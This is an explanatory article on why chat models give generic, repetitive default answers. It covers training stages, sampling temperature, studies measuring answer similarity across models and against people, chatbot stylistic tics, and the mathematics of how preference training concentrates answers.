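# Generic default answers from chat models, and how prompts and follow-up turns change them

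## What is a default output, and what can a user change?

A chat model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a language model trained to answer requests in conversation. Its default output is its answer to a request that doesn't specify style, audience or purpose. People often call these answers generic. A model tends to repeat itself across conversations, and models from other developers often give similar answers. A user can change the result by writing a fuller prompt, asking for several answers, or correcting the first answer in a later message (a follow-up turn). How much these changes help depends on what was wrong with the default.

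### One request, five chats

In *Here's Why AI Sounds So Generic* (2026), an article from the technology podcast network TWiT, host Mikah Sargent gave GPT-6 the prompt "Write a short text to my friend Sam canceling our dinner plans tonight." He sent it in five new chats, using a setting that excluded his saved memories and custom instructions.

All five replies cancelled dinner with an apology. Three contained the words "I need to cancel dinner tonight". The other two were identical and contained "I won't be able to make dinner tonight". None gave Sam a reason or proposed a particular day to reschedule.

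Sargent also asked five times for the capital of Australia and got the correct answer, Canberra, every time. Repetition can be a fault only when many answers would do equally well, as with a request for a way to cancel dinner. Researchers call it mode collapse when a model's answers to such a request concentrate on one or a few options.

Sargent, however, hadn't given a reason, so the request was underspecified, meaning it left out facts that separate a good answer from a bad one for this user. GPT-6 could have made up an excuse. *An LLM's Apology* (2025) is a benchmark that tests this skill by asking models to invent plausible reasons for backing out of plans and marking them down if the excuse sounds machine-written. But inventing an excuse unasked would have attributed a lie to the user, so leaving it out was the reasonable default.

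Sargent then added to the prompt that work had run late and Thursday was an option, and asked for a casual, warm text under 25 words with no emoji. The replies in three new chats all met these requirements. He added everything at once, so the test can't separate the effect of each instruction, though some effects are obvious, such as Thursday appearing in the replies because it was in the prompt. In a last round, he also added two made-up examples of a clipped texting style, such as "Running 10 late, save me a seat?" The three new replies used the same style, and two of them were again identical.

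TWiT says that these few chats with one model can't establish why the replies were alike. They do provide a concrete example for working out what shapes a reply.

### How developers make a chat model

The process starts with a base model, a neural network that learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge collection of text. This training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions (Türkoğlu, 2026, *Large Language Models*). A base model has learned a lot from this text, but it continues text rather than reliably answering requests.

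Next, in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer trains the model to imitate good answers to example requests, including what *WildTrace* (2026) describes as the desired format and style.

Preference training then pushes the model towards answers that raters prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank answers, a reward model learns to predict the rankings, and training adjusts the chat model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the chat model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a reward model.

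In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model attempts tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics or code, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, summarizes the contributions of the training stages as knowledge, form, taste and judgment. This summary is useful but a little too simple. No program can check whether a text to Sam is good, so SFT and preference training presumably affect it more directly than RLVR does. Experiments are needed to determine which stage makes answers alike.

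The stages after the base model take a modest share of the training time. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of models whose data and intermediate versions are all public. The 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days from start to finish, with roughly 47 spent on the base model and nine on everything after, including repeat runs to compare settings. The developers also trained an "Instruct" version for ordinary conversation, and they describe its priorities as "typical user needs", such as avoiding excessive verbosity. That is a sensible target for a default, and it means the developers chose the default length and manner of answers to suit a typical user, before any particular user had asked a question.

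Developers vary the conventional order of training stages. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares models whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage. OLMo 2 went through SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. Apertus 1.5 put reinforcement learning before DPO and finished with a separate alignment stage. One experimental branch of Olmo 3 went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with no SFT. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 went through SFT and reinforcement learning twice, according to Verma. So "after preference training" can mean different things for different models, which matters when comparing studies.

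### What goes into a single reply

Once training ends, the model's weights stay fixed while people use it. Apart from the weights, a reply depends only on the text the model is given and on chance. Sargent jokingly called his style examples "post-post training", but they were extra text for the model to work from, so they did not change the weights or affect the next new chat.

| What shapes the reply | Who sets it | What an ordinary user can do |
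|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | The developer | Choose a different model |
| System prompt: instructions placed before the conversation | The company or developer that runs the chatbot | Usually nothing |
| Saved preferences: custom instructions and memory | The user, and the app as it stores details from past chats | Edit them, or open a chat that ignores them |
| The conversation so far | User and model between them | Add a correction, or start afresh |
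| The request | The user | Rewrite it |
| Random sampling | The provider | Ask again |

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public document on how its models should behave, lists "choosing sensible defaults" among its principles. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) defines a default as the assistant's "best guess" at what to do when neither user nor developer has stated a preference. Tone and style can shift on a hint, so a user who writes casually may get a casual answer, but truthfulness and objectivity are meant to hold unless someone explicitly asks for something else. The same post says that the assistant can rely only on what is observable in the current interaction and rarely has the user's full situation. It also describes the Spec as a target that production models don't yet fully meet, so the Spec is better evidence of what OpenAI wants from a default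 than of what any given default looks like.

Chance enters through sampling. The model computes a score for every possible next token, converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how far the draw favours the leading candidates. If token $i$ has score $z_i$ and the temperature is $T$, its probability is

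$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose three openings for the text to Sam, each treated as a single token for simplicity, have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes these to about 78%, 20% and 2%, while raising it to 2 gives about 47%, 33% and 19%. If training has instead made the probabilities 99%, 0.9% and 0.1%, the most likely opening still comes up about 89% of the time at a temperature of 2.

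This is why raising the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, reduces sameness less than one might expect. A high enough temperature flattens any probability distribution, so the overview *Generative AI mode collapse* overstates the case when it calls temperature useless on preference-trained models. But flattening the distribution also makes nonsense more likely. According to spintax.site's *Why AI product descriptions all sound the same* (2026), Peeperkorn and colleagues tested temperature in 2024 and found only a weak correlation with novelty and a moderate one with incoherence.

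Several recent flagship models don't let users adjust temperature. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, tells developers to remove temperature from their requests whenever reasoning is on, and reasoning can't be turned off in GPT-6 Astra. LiteLLM's *Day 0 Support* also lists temperature as unsupported on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The only control users still have over sampling is to generate another response.

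With so many inputs, two people can get very different answers to what seems to them the same question. *An AI Odyssey Part 2 Prompting Peril* (2026) describes two colleagues who asked ChatGPT whether something was technically possible. One got a flat no, and the other got a yes with the name of the OpenAI programming interface to use. The wording, the custom instructions and the conversation history may all have caused the difference. According to the post, many such factors are hard for a user to control or inconvenient to vary by trial and error. A model only tends to give its default answer, and on some questions chance determines whether the user gets the right answer.

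### Three meanings of "generic"

People use the word "generic" for at least three complaints. Answers can be too similar, across repeated tries or across different models. They can be written in a stock style, with phrases and layout that readers associate with chatbots. Or they can be poorly tailored to the person who asked.

All of these complaints applied to Sargent's first five replies. Supplying the reason and the new date fixed much of the poor fit, and the sample texts changed the style. But the replies were still alike, and two of the last three read "Work ran late. Can't do dinner tonight. Sorry. Thursday instead." A prompt that specifies the facts, length and style leaves fewer acceptable texts to choose from, so better fit may well bring more repetition. The repetition does Sam no harm, since he receives one message, but it would matter to someone sending forty.

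Curing likeness can leave the other complaints in place. The spintax.site test gave Claude Sonnet 5 eight facts about a water bottle and asked for a short product description, in 50 fresh sessions. It then repeated the exercise with one more sentence in the prompt, asking for originality. The wording spread out dramatically. On a scale where 1 means identical texts and 0 means no shared run of five words, average overlap fell from 0.205 to 0.017, and the number of different openings rose from one to 31. But new stock phrases moved in, with "without a fight" appearing in 48% of the supposedly original texts. The facts suffered too. The bottle fits most car cup holders, and by the site's count 20 of the 50 texts stretched that to something like nearly any cup holder. (Spintax.site promotes text templates as the alternative, so it has a stake in this result.)

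Stock style is perhaps the easiest of these to change directly. OpenAI tells developers that GPT-6 Astra leans towards detailed, formatted answers and may reuse phrases across sessions. It supplies an instruction they can paste in that bans "delve", "leverage" and "it's worth noting", among others. An instruction like that could improve the wording of a dinner text to Sam, but the text might still not explain why his friend isn't coming.

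### Variety, quality and satisfaction

The complaints need different measurements, and studies of default answers don't always distinguish between them. Measuring variety takes several replies to the same request. Quality is how well a single answer meets a standard, such as getting the facts right or staying within a word limit. Satisfaction is how the person who asked responds to the answer.

In the round where Sargent added details, all three replies met every requirement he had set, but only one sounded to him like something he might send.

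Larger experiments show similar gaps. Zheng and colleagues, as summarised by Türkoğlu, found that extra training on selected conversations raised older models' scores on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn chat judged by GPT-4, but changed their scores little on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. A rater's preference also isn't quite the same as a user's satisfaction. The raters for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that used human feedback, were about 40 mostly English-speaking contractors, and OpenAI said they did not represent everyone who would use the model.

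Variety is the easiest of the three to overlook because a user normally gets one answer at a time. *Generative AI mode collapse* suggests that the problem persists partly because preference training often makes each default answer look much better, while the loss of variety shows only across many outputs. Sargent noticed the matching texts because he had opened five chats, but someone who asks for a single message to cancel dinner has no reason to suspect that a stranger got the same one.

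## How generic are default answers?

Researchers measure how similar default answers are by giving many models the same request many times and comparing the responses. They consistently find that default answers to open questions are alike. Their estimates of how alike vary, largely because similarity is hard to measure and there are few good figures on how often people repeat each other.

### Comparing answers by meaning

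For the best-known experiment, reported in *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 real requests that have many reasonable answers, picked 100 of them, and sampled 50 answers to each from every model they tested.

Nobody can read that many answers side by side, so they used embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model assigns to a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If $a$ and $b$ are the embeddings of two answers, their cosine similarity is

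$$\text{similarity}(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The score is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 if the texts are unrelated.

Jiang and colleagues compared a model's 50 answers to one question with each other and found that the average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were also similar, with average similarity between two models ranging from 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair.

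They also pooled the 1,250 answers that 25 models gave to each question and looked at the 50 most similar. On average, those 50 came from about eight models. If every model had its own distinct answer, all 50 would have come from a single model.

Their main example was a request for a metaphor about time. They described two clusters of answers, a larger one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which it is a weaver.

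### How similar are two different ideas?

A score of 0.8 is far above the paper's baseline of 0.1 to 0.2, which comes from answers to unrelated questions. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that almost anything would beat that baseline. The baseline pairs, for instance, a blurb for a religion with an account of what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. Two people answering the same question would score far higher just by staying on topic.

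Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same question that contain different ideas, such as one metaphor in which time is a river and another in which it is a thief. Jiang's team shared the answers of 43 models for the analysis. For 50 questions, a clustering algorithm grouped the answers by their embeddings. For 15 questions, Claude Fable 5 labelled the main idea of each answer. The median similarity between answers with different ideas was 0.72 by clustering and 0.70 by labelling, so the 0.8 threshold is only about 0.1 above the median for answers that don't share an idea.

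| Pairs of answers | Share scoring above 0.8 |
|---|---|
| To different questions | About 0.05% |
| To the same question, with different ideas | 20% to 32% |
| To the same question, all pairs | 28% to 44% |

The gap between the last two rows is much smaller than the gap between the first and last, though it is larger with Jiang and colleagues' own figures. In their results, 61.2% of pairs passed 0.8 even with min-p, a sampling method its developers promoted as a way to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for different ideas.

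The stricter baseline may also be too strict because it comes from models' answers. If models share a way of writing about a topic, that style raises the similarity score even for answers with different ideas, which hides some of the sameness. Schaeffer and colleagues found that style alone added almost nothing to the similarity between answers to different questions, but they couldn't rule out an effect within a topic.

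Chat models' metaphors for time mostly use a river, rather than falling into the two clusters reported earlier. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new metaphors from 15 models, most of them newer than the models in the original test. A river appeared in 80.5%, followed by a long tail of rarer images. The original answers followed the same pattern, with a river in 90.2%, a thief in 4.5% and weaving in only 3.3%.

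The models look barely more original after this correction. If two people each received a random answer from the newer set, both would get a river about 65% of the time (0.805 × 0.805). But time was also an unflattering topic. Of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, it produced the least varied answers within a single model.

A set of answers with one dominant image and a few very different ones can have the same average similarity score as a set in which every answer is a mild variation on the rest. A user who asks for ten metaphors would much rather have the first set because it has at least a few surprises.

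Nobody knows how often people would make the river comparison, either. It goes back at least to Heraclitus, so models that favour it may be reproducing a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to collect answers from people online, but they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions and didn't use them as a baseline.

The count of eight models also has no human figure to compare it with. If answers showed no sign of which model wrote them, a random set of 50 would come from about 22 of the 25 models. Eight is closer to complete separation than to complete mixing, but 25 human writers answering the same question would also overlap somewhat.

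In an October 2026 revision of their paper, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that unrelated questions aren't a matched baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues reproduced the original measurement. Average similarity within their 15 models was 0.805, so the problem persisted despite the newer models in that group. I trust the finding that models repeat themselves and each other, but not 0.8 as a measure of how much.

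### Which word does a model pick?

One-word answers are easier to compare than longer ones because nobody has to judge how similar they are. For *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) sent 96 requests, such as "Name a tree" and "Pick a word", to 105 models from more than 20 developers and told them to reply with only one word. Each model answered each request eight times in separate conversations. Two answers counted as the same only if the words matched exactly.

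The models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time when asked to pick any word. In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of all answers. Answers from major developers' 87 models were at least as concentrated as those from the full group, so obscure models didn't cause this.

Parikh found that word frequency does not explain which word in a category models choose. For example, they choose "serendipity", which is not a common word.

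When models don't give the most common answer, they mostly give the same second choice. Tesla made up 95% of the inventor answers that weren't Edison, mustard 91% of the condiments that weren't ketchup, and broccoli 83% of the vegetables that weren't carrots. Even a request for something unusual got stock answers. In an earlier round with 44 models, "Name an unusual fruit" produced 12 different fruits, compared with four for the plain request, but durian and rambutan made up 78% of the answers.

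To compare models with each other, Parikh scores each answer by how surprising it would be to someone who had seen only the other models' answers. Suppose the other models gave $N$ answers in a category, containing $V$ distinct words, and $n$ of those answers match the one in question. The score in bits is

$$s = -\log_2 \frac{n+1}{N+V}$$

The added 1 keeps the score finite for a word that no other model used. A model's answer-choice surprisal is the average of these scores over all its answers, so a low value means the model tends to give the same answers as the others.

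For example, in a field of 840 answers with 10 distinct words, an answer that occurs 798 times scores $-\log_2(799/850)$, or about 0.09 bits. One that occurs four times scores $-\log_2(5/850)$, or about 7.4 bits. Each additional bit means the answer is half as likely.

Microsoft's Phi-4 had the highest average, at 5.30 bits, and Claude Opus 4.5 the lowest, at 1.00. GPT-6 Astra (1.41), Claude Fable 5.1 (1.30) and Grok 4.7 (1.20) were also well towards the conformist end. The exact figures depend on which models are included, but the ranking barely changed when Parikh removed each model's related models from the comparison.

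A high score can come from unusual preferences or from more random sampling. Parikh reran the census with a requested temperature of 0, a setting at which a model should pick its most likely token every time. WizardLM-2, an older model, fell from 3.04 bits to 0.94, the lowest score in the rerun, so its usual variety came mostly from chance. Phi-4 still came first, with 3.32 bits, so its preferences are unusual.

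Changing the temperature setting changed how spread out the answers were for only 58 of the 105 models. It made no difference for the other 47, which include every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 onwards. For those 47, the census measures the answers users get, but it doesn't separate the model's own tendencies from the effects of the provider's sampling settings.

Reasoning made answers more conventional. For 25 models that let users turn reasoning off, the average score was 2.10 bits without it and 1.54 with reasoning at its default setting. I would have expected the opposite. Perhaps a model that thinks about which tree would be a good example settles on the best-known one.

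### Are people any more varied?

Unlike the metaphor experiments, the census has a set of human answers for comparison. Psychologists have long asked people to list members of categories, and Parikh used norms from 2004 that cover 20 of the census's categories and record which answer each person gave first.

Models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 comparisons. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of models' answers and 36% of people's. Oak accounted for 95% of the trees that models named and 31% of those that people named first. At those rates, three people answering independently would all say oak about 3% of the time, and three models would do so about 86% of the time.

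Some ordinary answers were very rare among the models. When asked for a fruit, 14% of people named orange first, but only three of 828 model answers (0.4%) did. Every model in the census can presumably produce the word "orange" when a conversation calls for it.

The two exceptions were occupations and countries. "Doctor" was about equally popular with both groups. Two-thirds of the people named the United States, where they lived, while models named it twice in 820 answers and spread their choices over Japan, France, Canada and others. A chat model has no home country, and personal circumstances like this probably explain part of the variety in people's other answers too. If a request leaves out the user's circumstances, the model has nothing comparable to work from.

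The comparison isn't a matched experiment, because the people listed as many examples as they could while the models gave one word. Wording can also change the answers a great deal. Diamond made up 30% of answers to "Name a gemstone" but 88% when the request was for "a precious stone". For the six categories where the human survey was worded differently, Parikh used the survey's exact wording with a smaller group of 44 models.

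Each model answered eight times and each person once, which could skew the comparison. To check this, Parikh gave each model one vote, for its most frequent answer, in the 14 categories with complete human data. The models' most common answer still received 75% of votes, compared with 34% for the most common human answer.

The people were American undergraduates, and a broader sample would probably have given more varied answers, making the models look even more concentrated. However, the 20 categories lean towards ones with an obvious example, such as trees. In the median category of the full census, the favourite took 58% of the answers. Asking for one word is also an extreme case of a short request, because the answer has no room for the choices of tone, detail and structure that could distinguish two longer answers with the same basic idea.

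### Do newer models repeat each other less?

Release dates alone don't predict how conformist a model's answers will be. Parikh compared small models only with each other, and flagships likewise, across six developers. The correlation between release order and surprisal was −0.12, too weak to distinguish from chance.

The trend differed by developer. GPT, Gemini's Flash models, Grok and Qwen's flagships became more conformist over successive releases. Claude models did too at first, falling from 2.29 bits for Claude 3 Haiku to 1.00 for Opus 4.5. Some later Claude models were less conformist, with Fable 5 at 1.76 and Sonnet 5.5 at 1.98, but Opus 5.5 scored only 1.35.

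Where newer models became more conformist, the change was largest in categories that already had a strong favourite. In categories where one answer took at least 80% of the total, the newest model from each major developer averaged 0.48 bits, compared with 1.04 for the oldest. In the most open categories, the averages were 2.51 for the newest and 2.90 for the oldest.

DeepSeek's releases show that a developer can greatly change how varied a model's answers are without starting from a new base model. DeepSeek v3-0324 scored 1.61 bits, and the later v3.2, built on the same base, scored 3.23. The older model gave the same answer all eight times in 35 of the 96 categories, while v3.2 did so in seven. When asked for a language, v3.2 sometimes answered Esperanto or Swahili. The difference between the two models was much smaller at temperature 0, so the extra training had mostly widened the range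 of answers that v3.2 sampled from. In the next generation, v4 Pro fell back to 1.81 bits.

### The chatbot style

A model can give a different answer each time and still sound like a chatbot. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines a verbal tic as an expression or pattern that recurs with little connection to what the situation calls for. One example is canned empathy, where a model offers the same reassurance to people with different troubles. A single sympathetic phrase may suit its conversation, so the phrase has to recur across comparable conversations to count as a tic.

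Software can recognise the default style very reliably. In July 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI tested three commercial AI detectors, which caught nearly every passage that a model had written from a simple prompt. They missed roughly one in five passages when the model was imitating a particular author, and imitations were hardest to detect in scientific prose. The detectors rarely flagged the human writing, which came from 99 established authors. Models can evidently write in other styles, but they tend not to unless the prompt calls for it.

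Models also have recognisable styles. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to tell which of five models had produced a text, and it was right 97.1% of the time, according to Fast Company Middle East. GPT-4o, now an old model, used "utilize" more than the others, while DeepSeek favoured "certainly". This is compatible with the Hivemind results, because two models can both compare time to a river but use different words.

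Length and layout contribute to how generic an answer seems. Developers choose different defaults for them, so a long bulleted answer may be typical of GPT-6 Astra but not of Olmo 3.

Set phrases and punctuation are easier to track. For Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, researchers counted some of the best-known marks in a large sample of English-language web pages published since ChatGPT came out. These are their half-yearly averages, in uses per 10,000 words:

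| Mark | Jan 2023 | Jan 2024 | Jan 2025 | Jul 2025 | Jan 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "AI vocabulary", such as "delve" and "testament" | 11.9 | 25.7 | 24.8 | 28.2 | 26.0 |
| Em dashes | 5.8 | 5.3 | 6.3 | 8.6 | 11.2 |
| "It's not just X, it's Y" | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| Oxford commas | 34.0 | 46.3 | 48.4 | 51.1 | 55.5 |

The words more than doubled in frequency during 2023 and then levelled off. Em dash use hardly changed until 2025, when it rose sharply. A reader who learned in 2023 to watch for "delve" would have had no particular reason to watch for dashes.

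Models may now be dropping some of the older words. AI vocabulary became slightly rarer between July 2025 and January 2026, even though the share of .com pages with signs of AI authorship rose from 6.6% to 9.4%. If models had kept using these words at the same rate, the words would probably have become more common. But Pew counted words written by people and models together, so this is a guess about the models.

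People's word choices change too. The Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters* describes research led by Hiromu Yakura on words that ChatGPT overused, including "delve", "swift" and "meticulous". Speakers in conversational podcasts and academic YouTube talks used these words more after ChatGPT's release. As people use them more, the words become weaker evidence that a machine wrote a text.

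A fixed list of AI giveaways therefore goes out of date as old giveaways fade and new ones appear. *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts* (2026) offers an alternative, the Lexical Alignment Score, which identifies words that models overuse and needs no list of candidates beforehand. Such a measure should be easier to repeat for each new model and should help catch replacements, such as "without a fight" in the water bottle descriptions that were supposed to be original.

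### What happens when the user supplies the content?

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) separates style from ideas more cleanly, because the model starts with a finished text. GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrote 1,000 Reddit posts and 1,000 computer science abstracts from before ChatGPT's release. The prompts were neutral, such as requests to rephrase the text or correct its grammar. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the work in August 2026, but all three models are now old.

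The researchers scored each text for the complexity of its writing and compared the variance of the scores before and after models rewrote the texts. Rewriting reduced the variance by 21% to 50%, depending on the model and the dataset. This means the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a score from the mean, fell by about 11% to 29%. The rewritten texts were noticeably closer to each other in complexity but still differed considerably.

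Rewriting didn't always reduce variance. Variance fell from 0.0091 to 0.0045 when Llama 3 rephrased the Reddit posts, but rose from 0.0090 to 0.0111 when it corrected the grammar of the abstracts.

Sourati and colleagues looked for the same narrowing in about 780,000 Reddit stories, local news articles and research abstracts. Variance in complexity fell in all three groups after ChatGPT's release, though the decline among the abstracts had begun earlier. Growth in AI use predicted later declines in variance on Reddit and in the abstracts, but not reliably in the news. The rewriting experiment is better evidence of what models do to a text, because the researchers had each text before and after a model rewrote it.

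The rewriting seems to have preserved most of the content. In 87% of comparisons, the embedding similarity between an original and its new version exceeded 0.95. The Hivemind study used a different embedding model, so this 0.95 isn't directly comparable to its 0.8. A rewrite can also score high despite a change that matters to the writer.

That concern comes up in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, a March 2026 study by researchers at Google DeepMind, the University of California, Berkeley and elsewhere. According to a summary by Originality.ai, which sells AI detection software, models could change a text's tone and style significantly even when the prompt told them to focus on grammar. The study also found that extensive use of models made argumentative essays more neutral. An essay that argues its case less firmly has lost some of its content, even if an embedding model rates the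 two versions as very similar.

The rewrites in Sourati and colleagues' experiments also moved towards a particular kind of voice. The researchers trained classifiers to predict writers' traits from their original texts, then applied them to the rewritten versions. Accuracy fell by about six percentage points on average but remained above chance. The classifiers erred in consistent directions, more often labelling the writers as older, male or Democrats, and less often as high in empathy.

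## Why does training on human preferences favour typical answers?

People choosing between two equally good answers tend to pick the more familiar one. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that preference training amplifies this mild preference until models strongly favour stock answers. Other researchers have found that the training can make a model converge on a single answer even if raters don't prefer familiar ones. Reward models add other biases, such as giving higher scores to jargon and vague claims.

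### How a mild taste becomes a strong habit

People tend to like things more after seeing them repeatedly, and to think text is truer and better when it is easy to read. Zhang and colleagues therefore expect raters to favour conventional text, a tendency they call typicality bias.

To put this into an equation, they need a measure of how typical a text is. They use the probability that a base model assigns to it, because common ideas and phrasing are easier to predict. For a request $x$ and an answer $y$, they write the reward as

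$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is how useful the answer really is, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the base model's probability for the answer, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. The full equation also has a noise term, which is the same for every answer to a request and cancels out. If $\alpha$ is 0, raters reward usefulness alone. If $\alpha$ is positive, the more typical of two equally useful answers gets the higher reward.

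RLHF doesn't usually maximise reward alone. A model trained that way could drift into odd text that happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence term measures how far the trained model's probabilities $\pi$ have moved from the starting model's. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily this movement is penalised, so a low $\beta$ lets the probabilities move further to increase reward.

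This problem has a known exact solution. Multiply each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. With the biased reward above, the typicality term becomes an extra power of the starting probability:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

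Suppose a base model tells three jokes that people find equally funny, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and $\alpha/\beta$ is 2, so $\gamma$ is 3. Cubing the probabilities gives 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008. Dividing each by their sum, 0.16, gives about 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. The first joke started out 2.5 times as likely as the third and ends up about 16 times as likely.

If raters were unbiased, $\gamma$ would be 1 and the three jokes would keep their original probabilities. A $\gamma$ of 3 has the same effect as lowering the temperature from 1 to 1/3, except that it applies to whole answers rather than to one token at a time.

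Differences in usefulness can still outweigh the bias toward typical answers. If the question is about Australia's capital, Canberra is so much more useful than any other answer that typicality hardly matters. If the request is for a metaphor about time, many answers are about equally good, so typicality determines which one people prefer.

The argument may also help explain why rival developers' models give similar answers. Developers train base models on much of the same public text, so their models probably start with similar answers as the most likely ones. If preference training then makes each model's most likely answers even more likely, the models become more alike, even if no developer copies another. DPO has no separate reward model, but it is derived from the same exact solution, so biased preferences would have the same effect there.

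The bias towards typical answers is in the preferences that a reward model learns, so a more accurate reward model wouldn't help. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) makes the same point and adds that the problem persists with more preference data. But it notes that mode collapse isn't guaranteed, since some models give more varied answers than the data they are meant to match.

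### Do raters really prefer typical text?

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and for overall helpfulness. They found 6,874 pairs of equally correct answers, as rated, to the same request, then checked whether the more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating.

More typical answers were more likely to win. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 when typicality was measured with Llama 3.1 405B's base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5's, each with a standard error of 0.07. An answer's chance of winning rose by 17 to 19 percentage points as the difference in typicality went from one standard deviation below average to one above. Using all 28,283 pairs and adjusting statistically for correctness lowered the estimates of $\alpha$ to between 0.46 and 0.49.

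A second check in *Verbalized Sampling* covered four preference datasets and five base models. The base models gave the preferred answer the higher probability 51.6% to 61.7% of the time (chance would be 50%). With 2,500 pairs per dataset, the margin of error is about two points, so the lowest figure isn't clearly above chance. One of the datasets used GPT-4's judgements instead of people's.

The HelpSteer result is good evidence that typical text wins more often, but it doesn't prove that raters reward typicality for its own sake. The pairs were matched only on correctness. A clear, complete and well-organised answer may be both easier to predict and more helpful than a muddled one with the same facts. Some of the measured $\alpha$ could therefore reflect a reasonable preference for better writing.

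The estimates can't go straight into the formula for $\gamma$ either, because the theory uses the log-probability of a whole answer, whereas the test used the average per token. For a 200-token answer, the whole-answer figure is 200 times the average. Each additional token also lowers the probability of the whole answer. Taken literally, the theory would therefore favour short answers, which chat models don't tend to give.

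The formula also treats the base model as the starting point for preference training, but developers usually start from a model that has been through SFT, which may already have narrowed its answers. Nobody outside the companies knows the $\beta$ used to train most commercial models. The test supports the direction of the effect, but the $\alpha/\beta$ of 2 in the joke example is only an illustration.

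### One peak without biased raters

Preference training can narrow a model's answers even if $\alpha$ is 0. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, analysed the same exact solution without assuming anything about raters. For two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ with rewards $R(y_1)$ and $R(y_2)$, they derived

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{R(y_1)-R(y_2)}{\beta}$$

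When $\beta$ is small, the last term turns small differences in reward into enormous differences in probability. If two answers start out equally likely and one scores 0.1 higher, a $\beta$ of 0.1 makes the higher-scoring answer 2.7 times as likely as the other. A $\beta$ of 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, makes it more than $10^{43}$ times as likely, so in practice a user would never see the other.

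Training on human preferences favours typical answers because a model gets the highest average reward by always giving the top-scoring answer, even if another scores almost as well. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) warned that maximising reward alone collapses a model's range of answers. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the pressure towards a single answer to maximising average reward. The KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from its starting behaviour, only counteracts this pressure, and developers have to tune it carefully.

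If two answers earn equal rewards, the last term disappears and they keep their original ratio. This usually happens in RLVR, where every correct answer scores 1. If a base model is 15 times as likely to give one correct answer as another, the optimally trained model keeps that ratio, whatever $\beta$ is.

GX-Chen and colleagues tried this on a very simple task. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to pick 1 or 2 at random, and rewarded both answers equally. They repeated the training with different values of $\beta$ and random seeds. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the model ended up producing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the original model already favoured.

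That is a more severe collapse than the equation predicts for equal rewards. The ideal result would keep both numbers in their original proportions, with 1 still the favourite, but a few runs apparently switched to favouring 2. Chance probably contributed, because a model that happens to produce more 1s early on gets more training on producing 1s.

A more realistic test found a much milder effect. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on real chat requests using a reward model, then counted how many meaningfully different answers it gave to each test question. The average was 4.01 before training and 3.96 or 3.88 afterwards, depending on the algorithm. The standard errors were about 0.25, so these differences could easily be noise. A separate embedding-based measure fell more clearly, from 0.220 to about 0.193. The equation describes the result of perfect optimisation, and real training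 runs stop well short of that.

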